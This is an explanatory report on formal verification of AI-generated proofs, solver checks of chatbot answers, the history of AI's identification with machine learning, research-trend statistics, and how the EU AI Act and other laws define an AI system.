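def stepsLeft (waiting loaded : Nat) : Nat :=
  2 * waiting + loaded

theorem load_step (waiting loaded : Nat) :
    stepsLeft (waiting + 1) loaded
      = 1 + stepsLeft waiting (loaded + 1) := by
  unfold stepsLeft
  omega
```

The definition counts the loadings and unloadings that remain. The theorem states that loading one package lowers the count by exactly 1, for any numbers of packages. The proof follows `by`. The command `unfold` replaces `stepsLeft` with its definition, and `omega` is a procedure that solves the arithmetic. Lean turns these commands into a detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. If the language model made a mistake or `omega` had a bug, the check would fail rather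 than let a false theorem pass.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the Lean proof checker. The conjecture concerns problems in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of either variable determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because one choice determines the next. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from problems in which hardly any can.

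This has consequences for many practical problems. Suppose a city wants to post guards at junctions so that every street has a guard on at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing at most 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the construction in the proof completely new. A proof checker only accepts or rejects what it is given, so the idea came from the learned model.

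In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which also passed the proof checker Lean, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts and the mathematician Gil Kalai reported. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. It held that any two corners are joined by a path whose number of edges grows only polynomially with the number of faces. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for optimisation with linear constraints, moves along these edges. The disproof means that on some polyhedra it can need more than polynomially many steps, even if it always picks the best edge.

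Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its axioms and definitions, but it can't determine whether the formal statement matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. If somebody defined "polyhedron" incorrectly, Lean could accept a proof that didn't settle the conjecture. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement, while Lean's kernel can check the proof. They also have to rule out shortcuts such as `sorry`, a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. LeanPlan automatically rejects any heuristic whose files contain `sorry` or add new axioms.

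### Checking a chatbot's answers

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal statement. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, handle questions about written rules, such as a company's refund policy. A language model translates the policy into logic, and someone at the company reviews and tests the translation. When the chatbot answers a customer, a language model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks them against the policy.

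Suppose a delivery firm refunds customers whose parcels are more than two days late, unless the customer gave the wrong address:

$$\text{refund} \leftrightarrow (\text{days late} > 2) \land \lnot\,\text{wrong address}$$

A customer writes that a parcel is three days late, and the chatbot promises a refund. The solver looks for cases consistent with the policy and the customer's statement. It finds one in which the promise is false, because the customer gave the wrong address, and another in which the promise is true. The check therefore reports that the answer holds only under an unstated assumption, and the chatbot can ask about the address before promising anything. If the parcel were one day late, the promise would be false in every case, and the check would report a contradiction.

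The solver is as reliable here as in Amazon's checks of access policies, but those policies are already written in a formal language, while here a language model has to translate everything into one first. Amazon tries to catch translation errors by producing several translations and comparing them, and it advertises up to 99% accuracy. Comparing them won't reveal a misreading that all the translations share. The check also doesn't verify the customer's statement that the parcel is three days late.

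## How machine learning came to stand for the whole field

Most people would say the delivery firm's chatbot is AI because of its language model, and would consider the solver that checks its promises ordinary software. An AI researcher in 1985 would probably have said the opposite. For decades, "artificial intelligence" mainly meant work on search, logic and rules, and people who built neural networks were outsiders.

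### When neural networks were on the outside

John McCarthy later wrote that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals, where much early work on neural networks took place. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told a 2023 panel that the name was meant to distinguish the field from neural networks, according to Gill (2023), in *CCC at AAAS Panel Recap*. This is only partly right, since the Dartmouth proposal listed "neuron nets" among its topics and one of its authors, Marvin Minsky, had built a neural network machine.

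The two camps moved further apart in the 1960s. The best-known neural network of the time was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. In its simplest form it has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and it switches on if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > t$, where training sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $t$. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about what such machines can't do. For example, no choice of weights and threshold makes this one switch on when exactly one input is 1 and stay off otherwise. To stay off when both inputs are 0, it needs a $t$ that isn't negative. To switch on for either input alone, it needs $w_1$ and $w_2$ to each be greater than $t$. But then $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than $2t$, which is at least $t$, so the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are 1. Networks with more layers don't have this limit, but a practical way to train them became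 widely known only in the 1980s.

In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) write that symbolic researchers long mocked and ostracised work on neural networks. The paper measures the rivalry by comparing citations to 106,278 papers on neural networks with citations to 65,522 papers on symbolic AI. Symbolic work led in citations from the early 1960s, and neural networks clearly overtook it in the mid-1990s.

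That date is somewhat uncertain because it depends on the search terms. The list of symbolic terms includes "expert system", "Lisp" and "Prolog" but not "ontology", "constraint satisfaction" or "multi-agent". Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from researchers changing their vocabulary.

Researchers also chose their labels carefully. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen report that in the early 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and others avoided the term "neural networks" because it was controversial among AI researchers. By the 2000s, researchers often avoided the term "AI" instead. In an essay for the publisher O'Reilly, written in the late 2010s, a conference organiser recalls that people said "machine learning" when calling a project AI "was hardly respectable". Machine learning became shorthand for "the parts of AI that work".

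Machine learning at that time didn't mainly mean neural networks. In *Topic Space Trajectories*, Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika (2020) analysed about 61,000 abstracts, mostly from machine learning conferences and journals. The share about neural networks fell from the mid-1990s, when many researchers switched to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. The share about planning and reasoning also fell, partly because the data came to include new journals and conferences on other subjects.

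### 2012 and the return of the name

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton left the right category out of its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

For *La revanche des neurones*, the French version of their paper, Cardon and colleagues interviewed a computer vision researcher who said that the result had wrecked ten years of careful tuning. In his account, somebody asked Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, whether the winning model differed fundamentally from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun replied that it was exactly the same. (The researcher remembered the error rates as 17% and 27%, so his memory of the conversation may not be exact either.)

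Computers, however, had changed a great deal. Krizhevsky trained the network on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games. The price of GPU computing fell by more than 99% between 2006 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on AI.

Large companies soon hired the leading researchers. Hinton and his two students joined Google in 2013, and later that year Facebook appointed LeCun to run its new laboratory, Facebook AI Research. People who had once been outsiders in AI were now running laboratories with AI in the name. Cardon and colleagues quote the computer scientist Michael Jordan, who observed that the research agenda of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, now dominates under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence".

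The O'Reilly essay describes AI as "almost synonymous with deep learning", which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It criticizes the presentation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of deep learning, since the program also relied on tree search. The AI Index similarly uses "notable AI models" to mean learned models. It reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 from 2025 and universities produced one. A new planner or SAT solver would not normally appear on such a list, however good it was.

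### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is people's tendency to stop calling something AI once computers can do it. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter popularised a version of this idea, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, and credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. A task that only people can do seems to require intelligence until a program can do it with a calculation that anyone can look up.

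Many of symbolic AI's successes have stopped being seen as AI in this way. Few people would describe a navigation app's route search as AI, or the solver that works out which software packages can be installed together. The same has happened to some of machine learning's successes. In the 1990s, banks used neural networks to read handwritten amounts on cheques, which most people would now call scanning.

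Under the AI effect, people stop calling old successes AI, whether or not they used machine learning, but still count recent ones. Since 2012, most of the famous successes have come from machine learning, so the effect plausibly explains part of why machine learning came to stand for the whole field. This is hard to test because there is little systematic evidence of what people called these programs when they were new.

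Work can also lose the label for the opposite reason. After the market for expert systems collapsed, sellers had good reason to call their products something else. Ora Lassila, one of the founders of the Semantic Web, has suggested that its researchers used the terms "software agents" and "knowledge representation" because AI had a bad name at the time. In both cases, symbolic work continues under another name and the public stops thinking of it as AI.

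### Counting papers

The AI Index counted about 258,000 English-language AI papers from 2024 and labeled them by topic. The percentages below are shares of all those papers.

| Label | Papers | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 195,890 | 76% |
| Computer vision | 118,490 | 46% |
| Pattern recognition | 59,050 | 23% |
| Natural language processing | 52,990 | 21% |
| Generative AI | 34,210 | 13% |
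| Knowledge-based systems | 20,590 | 8% |
| Evolutionary computation | 17,460 | 7% |
| Multi-agent systems | 13,970 | 5% |
| Logic and reasoning | 11,500 | 4% |
| Robotics | 5,010 | 2% |

The AI Index itself gives machine learning a lower share, 37%, because it divides by the total number of labels rather than the number of papers. A paper can have several labels, so one about a neural network that reads X-rays might count under machine learning, computer vision and pattern recognition. The ten labels add up to about 529,000, or roughly two per paper, and machine learning's 195,890 is 37% of that total. The 76% figure is the share of papers, so it is the better measure of how much AI research involves machine learning.

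The 76% of papers labeled as machine learning can include work on other parts of AI, since a paper on a planner with a learned heuristic could reasonably have that label too. About 62,000 papers don't have the label, which is a lot of research in areas the public barely associates with AI.

A program assigns the labels, and it probably misses many robotics papers. It labels only 5,010 papers as robotics, yet two robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, had a combined attendance of about 15,000 in 2025. Planning, search and constraint solving don't appear among the ten labels, so the table can't show how large those areas are.

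Attendance at conferences in 2025 was even more lopsided:

| Conference | Main subject | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 26,380 |
| AAMAS | Agents and multi-agent systems | 600 |
| ICAPS | Planning | 270 |
| KR | Knowledge representation | 180 |

NeurIPS drew about 25 times as many people as the other three combined. These figures exaggerate the gap in research, because planning and reasoning researchers also go to general AI conferences such as AAAI, which had 6,290 attendees, and IJCAI, which had 2,370. The totals also include online attendees, whom organisers find hard to count.

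### Did the other areas shrink?

The AI Index counted about 102,000 AI papers in 2013, and the total had grown to about two and a half times that by 2024. A subject could therefore have lost 60% of its share of the field and still have published as many papers in 2024 as in 2013.

Most studies measure only each topic's share of research. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that the share of symbolic topics fell on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. The share rose for 45 topics, fell for 34 and stayed roughly stable for 71. The stable group includes search and genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by selection and random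 change. Over the same period, the number of conference papers in their data grew eightfold and the number of journal papers 18-fold, so even topics with a stable share grew many times over.

Research on software agents may actually have declined. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen found 16,700 Google Scholar results for the phrase "software agents" from 2005 to 2009 and 13,700 from 2020 to 2024, a fall of 18%. But researchers may have started using other phrases, such as "AI agents".

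Belfiore and colleagues grouped topics that often appear together into themes. A theme covering reasoning, logic programming and multi-agent systems was central to AI research from 1995 to 2004, then disappeared from their results. It may have fallen just below the cutoff, because their software returned only six to nine themes for each period. They also classed machine learning as declining in 2005–09, so a decline in one period is weak evidence that a subject has ended.

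The AI Index describes attendance at ICAPS and KR as stable. This suggests that most smaller areas held steady or grew more slowly than machine learning, and that a few shrank.

### Has AI research become narrower?

Zhou and colleagues measured how unevenly papers were spread across their 150 topics, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all topics are the same size and close to 1 if one topic has nearly all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose. They suggest that deep learning may have overshadowed other topics, but they didn't test this explanation. The change in inequality was also a side result in a study of which topics different countries specialise in.

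The Gini coefficient can also rise without any topic shrinking. If four topics have 100 papers each, the coefficient is 0. If one topic then grows to 700 papers while the others stay at 100, the coefficient rises to 0.45.

Klinger and colleagues looked for narrowing directly, using three measures of diversity, and found different timing. Two of the measures, which depend on how evenly papers are spread across topics, rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third, which depends only on how different the topics are from one another, levelled off earlier.

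The disagreement about 2012 to 2017 may come from the choice of papers. Zhou and colleagues took papers from established AI journals and conferences, while Klinger and colleagues used arXiv, where 94% of the AI papers in their data appeared after 2012. Diversity could have risen on arXiv partly because researchers from more subjects started posting their work there. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results when they repeated the analysis with the same number of papers from every year, but this corrects only for the number of papers, not for changes in who was posting them.

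Both studies therefore give some support to the idea that AI research stopped broadening in the 2010s, but neither shows a collapse in variety. Klinger and colleagues' data end in 2020 and Zhou and colleagues' data end in 2021, so neither study covers the boom that followed ChatGPT. Klinger and colleagues concede that some diversity may be worthless, for example if researchers stick to an old method because they lack the skills or computers for a better one.

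### The Semantic Web in histories of AI

In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed that software agents would use the Semantic Web to run errands for people, such as scheduling meetings. This was an AI project by most textbook definitions. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen asked whether histories of AI treat it as one.

One study collected 16 charts of AI's booms and "winters", the periods when interest and funding fell. It converted the height of each chart's line to a scale from −10 to +10, then combined the results. The combined chart showed a winter from 1995 to 2010, and none of the 16 charts showed the Semantic Web or software agents as a boom. Yet mentions of the Semantic Web in English-language books peaked between 2005 and 2010.

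The charts are weak evidence about the history itself, since several come from blogs and someone judged the height of each line by eye. These flaws matter less here because Pitkäranta and Hyvönen were studying how people tell the history.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's evidence for the size of the Semantic Web is shakier. They report 3.4 million Google Scholar results for it, compared with 5.5 million for machine learning. But the same method gives 6.1 million for "large language models", a much newer subject, so the searches must be returning many papers that aren't about the topic. They themselves call the counts indicative.

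Even so, the Semantic Web was a substantial research effort. Leaving it out makes the years before 2012 look emptier than they were, and makes it easier to present the history of AI as a long wait for neural networks. A historian could fairly reply that the charts show public excitement and money, and that the Semantic Web never produced the agents it was meant to.

### Explaining the shift

The most convincing explanation for researchers' move to machine learning is that it gave better results. The gap in the 2012 competition was too large to be luck, and deep learning went on to improve speech recognition and translation as well. Those continued improvements would be unexpected if researchers had only been following a fashion.

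The results depended on hardware, though. Klinger and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because it suits the available computers. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of these multiplications at once. A SAT solver's next step usually depends on the result of its last one, which helps explain why SAtRes' solver gained so little from 800 processor cores. The success of neural networks then attracted investment in data and computers, which made the networks better still. Symbolic methods might have improved faster with chips designed for them, but nobody knows by how much.

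Money from companies probably reinforced the trend. Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for around 10% of participation in AI research on arXiv, ten times their share in other subjects. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as other papers, after adjusting for topic and year. Companies also covered a narrower range of topics than other institutions and did relatively little symbolic work. But they may have joined a trend that was already under way rather than steered other researchers. Klinger and colleagues say they didn't test for cause and effect.

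The evidence that fashion played a part is mostly testimony. On the panel that Gill summarised, Mitchell blamed a tendency to follow trends, which funding agencies reinforced. David Danks said that at one time you wouldn't have been invited to a major AI conference without a paper on neural networks. Bo Li recalled that by 2012 all research was about deep neural networks. Li exaggerated, since Belfiore and colleagues class deep learning as a niche theme until 2014. But all three were describing pressure they had seen in their own field, and researchers who need grants and publications have reason to yield to it.

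Deep learning is also easier to start using than many other methods. The O'Reilly essay quotes the programmer François Chollet as saying that a small set of basic techniques can achieve a surprising amount, so companies could train developers who had no doctorate. There is little evidence about university teaching. Russell and Norvig's textbook covers far more than machine learning, but its table of contents doesn't show which chapters lecturers assign.

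All of this explains why machine learning grew, but it could have grown under its own name, as it had in the 2000s. Demand is probably the best explanation for the change of name. The O'Reilly essay says that once everyone wanted AI, "machine learning applications are AI again", and reports receiving many proposals for AI conferences that described standard machine learning. This is one organiser's experience, but it fits the earlier pattern, in which researchers dropped "neural networks" and then "AI" when those names were unpopular.

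## What the law counts as artificial intelligence

Sellers can choose whether to call a program AI based on what customers want, but legislators need a firmer definition because companies have to know whether a law applies to them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one of the most closely studied definitions. If a program that decides who gets welfare benefits is an "AI system" under the Act, its developer will have to manage its risks, document how it works and make sure that people can oversee it. Those duties don't apply to a program that makes the same decisions but falls outside the definition.

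### Article 3(1)

The European Commission's detailed advice, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), divides the definition in Article 3(1) of the Act into seven parts.

| An AI system… | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| runs on a machine | A paper form |
| has some autonomy | A tool that a person controls entirely by hand |
| may adapt after deployment | Nothing, because this part is optional |
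| has explicit or implicit objectives | Very little |
| infers from its input how to generate outputs | Software that only carries out fixed instructions |
| produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little, since these are only examples |
| can influence a physical or virtual environment through its outputs | Software whose output affects nothing |

The autonomy requirement excludes almost no software. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, objects that most programs, including word processors, run automatically once they are written. The definition therefore relies almost entirely on the inference requirement to separate AI from other software.

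Because adaptiveness is optional, a program that never learns can still be an AI system. The legislators confirmed this in *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It names two groups of techniques that enable inference: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which work from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved". The same recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This exclusion is awkward because people usually write all the rules in an expert system too.

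The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software developed with any of the techniques listed in an annex. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) lists the annex's three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical methods, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. The third group could have covered much ordinary statistical software. The final Act has no such annex, and the recital keeps only the first two groups.

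### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission promised to update the guidelines as new questions arise (*The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025).

Paragraph 39 supports the view that AI is wider than machine learning. In it, the European Commission counts knowledge bases, inference engines, expert systems, and "search and optimisation methods" as logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The legislators had dropped search and optimisation along with the annex, so the paragraph brings them back under a different heading. One of its examples is an early expert system for medical diagnosis.

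Paragraph 48 excludes "classical heuristics", which are experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax search and a heuristic evaluation function. The Commission notes that such a program can assess positions without having learned from data, but this is equally true of the expert systems in paragraph 39. On this reasoning, Deep Blue wasn't AI when it beat Kasparov, unless its small use of grandmaster games qualified it.

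Paragraph 55 adds to the confusion by mentioning "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without identifying them. The Commission contrasts them with self-driving cars, which must handle a practically infinite number of situations. No medical expert system from the 1970s could do that, so this ability can't be what makes the systems in paragraph 39 AI.

The exclusions also cover some machine learning. A weather model can fall outside the definition even if it uses machine learning to approximate how clouds behave and so produce forecasts faster. A satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth can also fall outside it. The Commission excludes these systems because the learned parts only make an established kind of calculation more efficient. It also excludes programs whose performance a basic statistical rule can match, such as a program that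 predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

One suggested sign that a program does only "basic data processing" is that people have used it in an established way for many years. This comes close to writing the AI effect into law. It's also a poor test, since expert systems are about 50 years old and the Commission still counts them as AI.

### Four systems

A medical expert system like MYCIN is almost certainly an AI system. It draws conclusions from encoded knowledge, and the Commission accepts that an expert system has enough autonomy if it can produce a recommendation from a person's input. The program reaches its conclusion about each patient by working out which rules apply and how to combine them, which is the best reply to the main objection, that people wrote all of its rules. Paragraph 55 leaves some doubt about simpler medical systems, because the Commission doesn't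 specify how many rules or how much complexity a system needs to count as AI.

A benefits calculator with fixed rules is probably not an AI system. Suppose it pays a housing supplement to anyone whose income is below €1,200 a month and whose rent is above €500. A programmer can write this rule as one ordinary instruction, which fits the Commission's description of basic data processing. But the programmer could also put the rule into a knowledge base and let an inference engine derive who is entitled. Both versions give every applicant the same answer. The Commission wants people to look at a system's "specific architecture and functionality", but the second version's architecture suggests that it is an AI system, while its functionality suggests that it is not. An agency might be able to avoid the Act by rewriting its expert system as plain code.

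Whether a system legally counts as AI can determine which duties apply to it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treats AI systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. One of its examples is a system that processes an application, checks it against external databases and generates a decision. That description fits both a calculator with fixed rules and a learned model.

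The recital's wording fits a PDDL planner almost perfectly. The domain file and the task file are a symbolic representation of the task to be solved, and people describe the actions without saying which ones to take. Paragraph 39 also covers search. Paragraph 48 is harder to satisfy, because most good planners rely on heuristics, and a planner applies a predefined algorithm just as a chess program does. One could distinguish the two on the grounds that a planner derives its heuristic from the domain model, whereas programmers wrote the chess program's evaluation function for chess alone, but the Commission doesn't mention this difference. A planner is probably an AI system, and the chess example is probably a mistake.

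Linear regression is the hardest of the four. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = w_0 + w_1 \times \text{income} - w_2 \times \text{missed payments}$$

and a program fits the three weights to records of past loans. This is machine learning by Mitchell's definition, though a very simple case of it. In paragraph 42, however, the Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation methods, and it gives linear and logistic regression as examples. This could mean that regression itself is outside the definition, or only that software for speeding it up is.

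In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that regression is exempt only when people use it for mathematical optimisation. A credit score would then be covered. This narrow reading of the exclusion seems better, because the heading above the paragraph refers only to systems for improving mathematical optimisation.

The Commission's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the Act. The Commission concedes that the excluded models can infer but says they don't go beyond basic data processing. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) points out that, according to the recital, the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing. If the Commission really meant to exclude regression, the paper concludes, the test for exclusion may have to be whether people specify a system's structure completely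 in advance and leave only the parameters to the data. That test would need refining, since engineers usually also fix a neural network's structure before training it.

Credit scoring is another high-risk use, and the draft guidelines give the example of a numerical score based on income and payment behaviour. If a bank manager chose the three weights by hand, the formula would be a rule defined by a person and probably exempt. If a program fitted the same weights to data, the formula might be high-risk AI. This is odd for the applicant, who gets the same score, but less odd for a regulator, since past loans can carry old discrimination into the weights. (So can a bank manager.)

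### Criticism and defence

Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) predicted that deciding whether a particular tool infers would be complex in practice. Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025) went further, arguing that before the guidelines one could at least summarise the definition as covering roughly any reasonably complex large-scale computing system, which was broad but easy to understand.

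Defences are harder to find. The National Law Review presents the exclusions as a way of ensuring that the Act's duties apply only to AI-driven technologies. That is sensible, but it works only if we already know which technologies those are. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no complete list is possible. It adds that the vast majority of AI systems won't face any requirements under the Act, so many borderline cases don't matter. These points are fair, and misclassifying a chess program would do little harm, but they don't explain why the Commission's own examples conflict.

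### Changes and court cases

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of an AI system. It postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as benefits and credit scoring to 2 December 2027. It also added an annex that is the best evidence yet that the legislators count symbolic methods as AI. Some high-risk systems need an outside body to assess them, and the annex lists the types of technology that such a body can apply to assess. One code covers symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems, and systems based on search and optimisation. Another covers "emerging" technologies, including "Agentic AI", although people were already building agents in the 1980s.

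The annex's codes apply only to programs that are already AI systems, so they don't settle the borderline cases. But a code for search would be strange if search-based programs were never AI. The amended Act also has a separate rule for high-risk systems that developers build without training a model. It applies the data quality requirements only to the test data.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, add little on this point. They state that not every automated decision-making system is covered and refer readers back to the 2025 guidelines.

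The courts may eventually clarify the definition. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian dispute between a telecoms company and a customer who hadn't paid his bills. The customer argues that the company's automatic fee calculation falls under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. In November 2024 the Bulgarian court sent the EU's Court of Justice 17 questions. Calculating a phone bill is close to simple fixed-rule arithmetic, so the case could test whether the definition covers such systems. However, Adam Leon Smith warned in May 2026, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither this case nor a second one could yet succeed under Article 86, so the judges may never reach the definition.

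A third case looks more promising. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), a Bulgarian court has asked whether high-risk AI includes software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters. Such a program may contain no machine learning.

### Definitions elsewhere

The EU took most of its wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which revised its own definition in 2023. Other definitions differ in ways that matter for a program such as a planner.

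| Definition | Main test | Does a PDDL planner count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (2023) | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard (2022) | An engineered system that generates outputs such as recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set | Yes |
| US defence authorisation act for 2019 | Fits any of five descriptions, one of which covers software agents that achieve goals by planning and reasoning | Yes |
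| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Perceives an environment, turns its perceptions into models automatically, and uses the models to suggest options | Doubtful |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | A broadly capable model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | No |

The OECD states that AI typically includes techniques such as machine learning and knowledge-based approaches. In its 2024 explanatory memorandum, it describes its definition of AI as deliberately inclusive, covering both simple and complex systems, and suggests that lawmakers may need extra criteria to narrow it for a particular purpose. The EU put this broad definition into a binding law, and the Commission had to find the narrowing criteria afterwards.

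The ISO standard defines inference as deriving conclusions from known premises, which can be facts, rules, models, features or raw data. MYCIN infers in this sense, but so does the benefits calculator, which derives a payment from an income, a rent and a rule. The European Commission says its own understanding of inference doesn't contradict the standard, but the Commission can't use the standard to exclude simple programs.

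Small differences in wording between the two federal American definitions can affect which systems count as artificial intelligence. The 2019 definition closely resembles the textbook idea of a rational agent. The 2020 definition requires a system to turn its perceptions into models "in an automated manner". A planner whose domain model came from an engineer doesn't obviously do this, and neither does MYCIN, since doctors typed in the facts. A robot that builds its own map would meet the requirement.

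California's law defines an AI model broadly, much as the OECD does, but applies its duties only to developers of very large trained models. No planner can meet the threshold, however capable it is, because nobody trains it. The EU's Act also combines a broad definition with narrower rules. Its chapter on general-purpose models covers models such as those behind chatbots, and it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. AI can therefore mean both symbolic systems and machine learning in one chapter of a law and only large learned models in another.

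### How wide the scope should be

The case for a wide scope is that a wrong decision hurts people whichever technique produced it. In the 2010s, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare claims with yearly tax records by averaging each person's income over the year. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, the average was $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have been earning while claiming. The government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people in this way. The calculation needed no machine learning, and under the Commission's guidelines it would almost certainly count as basic data processing.

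A wide scope also makes a law harder to evade and spares legislators from rewriting it whenever a new technique becomes popular. But a definition wide enough to cover Robodebt also covers most software that government offices use, and many of the Act's duties would make little sense for that software. A calculator with fixed rules has no training data to check for bias, and a lawyer can read its rules and challenge them. Other laws can deal with such programs. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts important decisions that are fully automated, whether or not the program is AI.

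A narrow scope makes most sense when the danger comes from a particular technology. California's legislators were worried about what very large models might be able to do, and the amount of computation used in training is a rough but measurable sign of a model's capabilities. Including planning and tax software would have added thousands of companies without addressing the risk. However, legislators have to keep revising a computation threshold because developers may find ways to build equally capable models with less computation.

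Technology's Legal Edge suggests increasing scrutiny with a system's autonomy and adaptability, rather than making an all-or-nothing choice. This would remove the sudden jump in scrutiny between a formula that a person wrote and the same formula fitted to data. But Robodebt didn't adapt at all, so regulators would also need to consider what a program decides and how many people it affects. The Act already does this for benefits and credit scoring, but only if the program first qualifies as AI.

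## The case for and against equating artificial intelligence with machine learning

People who say that "AI is machine learning" rarely specify what they mean, unlike California's legislators, who had to specify which programs their law covers. The sentence can mean at least three different things.

| Reading | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every AI method is a learning method | One AI method that doesn't learn |
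| Majority | Most AI today is machine learning | A fair count in which other methods come out ahead |
| Replacement | Learning will take over from the other methods | Jobs for which people keep choosing other methods even as learned models improve |

A person can easily hold one of these views without the others. In 2018, the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan wrote that most of what the public called AI was what specialists had called machine learning for decades. This is the majority reading, and Jordan meant it as a complaint about the label "AI".

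The argument that equating AI with machine learning misleads people has three premises: AI is defined by its aim, some working parts of AI don't learn from data, and people who equate the two draw false conclusions. If the first two premises are true, not all AI is machine learning. The third is about whether the mistake does any harm.

### Does usage settle the meaning?

McCarthy and the textbooks define AI by its builders' goals, which leaves the method open. One objection is that words mean whatever people use them to mean. "Computer" was once a job title for someone who did calculations, but nobody insists on that meaning now. Hobbs, in *What is Modern AI and Why it Shouldn't be Called AI*, observes that people often use "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably. If enough people do so, McCarthy's definition may be only of historical interest.

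The objection is right about how words get their meanings, but usage hasn't settled in this case. Textbooks, the OECD and the EU's AI Act use the wider sense. "AI" therefore has two current senses, and the universal reading is roughly true in the popular one and false in the technical one. People make mistakes when they take a statement that is true in one sense and apply it in the other. Suppose a manager at an insurance company has heard that AI can't explain its decisions. She might reject a rule-based claims program because the seller calls it AI, even though the program can print the rule behind every decision.

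A better objection is that defining artificial intelligence by its aim is too loose, since the definition then includes thermostats. Machine learning has a clearer boundary, because one can ask whether anybody fitted the program to data. This is a good reason to say "machine learning" when one means it, but it doesn't justify giving "artificial intelligence" the same boundary.

### Are planners and solvers still AI?

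Many people would accept that planners and solvers don't learn but deny that they are AI. The newsletter post *Not Everything is AI* objects to anyone who would "rub some AI on an algo just because it contains an IF statement". It discusses a proposal by EU governments to narrow the definition of AI in the draft AI Act. Even the narrowed text included logic- and knowledge-based approaches alongside machine learning, so it didn't support equating AI with machine learning.

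A more careful version of this objection assigns solvers to *operations research*, the mathematical study of how to manage things like schedules, inventory and transport. This is partly right, because George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947, years before the Dartmouth workshop, and a scheduling program based on it is better classed as operations research than as AI. But A\* and STRIPS came from AI research on a robot. Classifying methods by origin would also exclude from AI some parts of machine learning, such as logistic regression, which comes from statistics.

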